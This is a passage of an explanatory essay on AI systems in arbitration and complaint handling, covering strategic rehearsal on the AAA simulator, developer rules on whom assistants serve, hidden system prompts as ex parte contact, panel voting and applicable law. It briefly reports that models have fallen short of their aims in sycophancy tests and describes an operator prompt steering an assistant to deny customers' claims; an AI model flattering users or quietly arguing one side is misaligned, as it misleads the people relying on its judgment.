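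The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page calls the tool "Neutral by Design." The tool may weigh what it receives neutrally, but when a builder uses it to forecast a dispute with an owner, the builder's lawyers write the owner's side of the case. If they write it badly, the builder will get an overconfident forecast.

Rehearsing a case is useful, and lawyers have long practiced in front of mock tribunals, but the members of those tribunals would not decide the real case. The builder can rewrite its brief until the simulator rules in its favor, then file that version with a system that reasons the same way.

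Rehearsal also helps the builder decide whether to use the AI Arbitrator at all. Suppose that in 100 disputes the builder would win half before the AI Arbitrator and, independently, half before an ordinary arbitrator, and that the simulator correctly predicts the AI Arbitrator's award 80% of the time. The builder agrees to the AI Arbitrator only in the 50 disputes where the simulator predicts a win, and wins 40 of them. It takes the other 50 to an ordinary arbitrator and wins 25. An owner who always accepts the builder's choice will therefore lose 65 of the 100 disputes, although neither decision-maker favors builders.

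If the owner also rehearses and gets the same predictions, it will refuse to use the AI Arbitrator whenever the builder agrees to it. The builder goes back to winning 50, and neither side uses the system unless the savings are worth a likely defeat. Companies could avoid this by committing to the system in their contract, before a dispute arises. The AAA could also give each side the same number of trial runs, or require a party to disclose that it has rehearsed.

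### Whom an assistant serves

A customer has no say in a company's complaint assistant and so has to depend on the company and on the rules that developers set for their models.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026 lists three "principals" whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever an operator's system prompt contains, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and should not deceive or manipulate them against their interests. Claude may keep the system prompt confidential. It does not take instructions from third parties, but it should not deceive or harm them on a principal's behalf.

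OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. Its December 2025 version ranks OpenAI's own rules above an operator's instructions, and those above a user's. Text from anyone else, such as an opponent's letter that a user pastes into the chat, has no authority by default. Models should be honest and not pursue an agenda of their own. By default, they should also take an objective point of view and avoid flattery.

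These rules protect people differently depending on who set up the assistant. If the shipyard runs a complaint assistant, the customer is a user, and the model owes them some loyalty. If the yard's manager consults a personal assistant about the same complaint, the customer is a third party. The model is then working for the manager, though it should not lie to the customer or help cheat them.

Both developers promise that their models will deal fairly as agents, but neither promises that a model will be neutral between two disputants. An honest lawyer also deals fairly with the other side, but that does not qualify her to decide the case. Anthropic comes closest to promising neutrality when it compares Claude to a judge or a mediator, although that passage is about serving people who disagree over politics and morals, and operators can adjust the default. A company that advertises its assistant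 as an impartial judge of complaints is therefore promising more than the model's developer does. The developers' texts also describe aims, which models have fallen short of in tests of sycophancy.

### System prompts and ex parte contact

A hidden system prompt resembles ex parte contact because one side addresses the decision-maker in private and the other can't answer. Suppose the yard's prompt tells its assistant that bad weather excuses any delay and that it should try to close complaints without payment. A customer who saw the prompt could dispute the first point and would object to the second.

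In one respect the yard's prompt is worse than a private call. When a government lawyer told Mikva what losing the case might mean for the United States, Mikva was free to ignore him and had a duty to do so. Developers train models to follow an operator's instructions within limits, so the yard's assistant receives the prompt as orders. The assistant also has no colleagues to notice that it is pushing one side's case.

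The comparison is too harsh in other respects. A system prompt usually predates the dispute and applies to every customer. Much of it may be ordinary policy, such as a 30-day limit on returns, which would be unobjectionable if the company published it. Customers also know that the assistant on a company's website belongs to the company, just as everyone on a tribunal knows who appointed whom.

The biggest difference is that a prompt leaves an exact record. Sekolec's calls came to light only because someone secretly recorded them, and the tribunal then had to estimate what his colleagues had absorbed. An auditor could read the yard's prompt, delete the sentence about closing complaints, and run the same complaint again on a model that retains nothing from the first run. Keeping the prompt secret is therefore harder to excuse, because an outsider with access could easily check for harm.

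### Lists, disclosure, challenges and panels

In their Wolters Kluwer post on the Lemon claims, Ast, George and Dean suggest adapting arbitration's safeguards to AI models. Institutions would keep lists of approved models, and the record of each case would identify the model and version used. A party could challenge a model if its known leanings raised a reasonable suspicion of imbalance. Several models would decide together.

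An approved list helps only if whoever maintains it tests every new version, since an update can change the results. Disclosing the model and version is easy and makes outside testing possible, but the system prompt should be in the record too, because instructions can change a model's advice while the version stays the same. It would also help to require disclosure of whether the assistant is neutral or works for one side, much as the 2004 code requires party-appointed arbitrators to clarify their status.

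Under *Urbaser*, a settled legal view does not disqualify an arbitrator, and a model's strict application of the burden of proof may be no worse than such a view. A large swap gap would be a better ground for challenging the model, because it would show that the verdict depends on who is asking.

Ast, George and Dean hope that large panels can average out the models' leanings, and ask whether challenges would then be necessary. Averaging works when the models lean in different directions, but when they lean the same way, voting strengthens the shared leaning. Suppose that in evenly balanced claims each model independently has a 40% chance of finding for the customer. A majority of five models will do so only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. Panels therefore need members with known and opposing tendencies, so it still matters who selects them.

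### What the law requires

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 governs when American courts enforce an arbitration award. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) argues that the Act does not cover an award made entirely by AI. When Congress passed it, "arbitrator" meant a person, and the grounds for vacating an award, such as corruption and evident partiality, make sense only if the arbitrator is capable of them. Parties can agree to be bound by a machine's decision, as they can by a coin toss, but in his view a court can't confirm the result under the Act.

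Imre Szalai disagrees and thinks the Act is flexible enough about the parties' choices to cover AI. David Horton agrees with Evans that the Act applies only to decisions by a person, but concludes that each state may then make its own rules.

Evans believes the AAA's system is probably acceptable because a qualified human reviews the draft, can reject it and takes responsibility for the award. Horton told Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. A court would therefore struggle to verify that the review was genuine. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man alleged that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case, but in December 2025 a federal court dismissed his petition for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the allegation.

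If Congress does allow AI awards, Evans wants to require specific consent, which a standard-form clause would not provide. That would protect someone opening an account with a company like Lemon much better than a notice in the terms of service. He also wants testing for bias and new grounds for judicial review, since "partiality" may not cover a model that consistently leans one way.

A California law enacted on September 30, 2026 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). Arbitrators who want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record must first tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment. The law should take effect in January 2027. It refers simply to "an arbitrator," so it appears to cover party-appointed arbitrators as well as neutral ones.

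The AAA had opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), which analyzed a broader draft. That draft would also have barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a decision, but the final text omits that ban. How the law applies to the AI Arbitrator is still uncertain. The AAA can argue that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they may rewrite every word, while an unhappy party can quote the AAA's rules on the AI's "preliminary decision." The parties' consent may not help, since the new section makes no exception for it. Horton warned in February that a state's categorical ban might conflict with federal arbitration law, so the courts may have to decide that as well.

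The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it helps courts apply the law to facts or is used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. High-risk systems need human oversight, transparency and record-keeping. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for this category. A system like the AI Arbitrator would probably qualify as high-risk. A company's assistant that rejects complaints on the company's behalf probably would not, because its answer is not a binding resolution by a third party, even though the customer had no say in choosing it and can't see its instructions.
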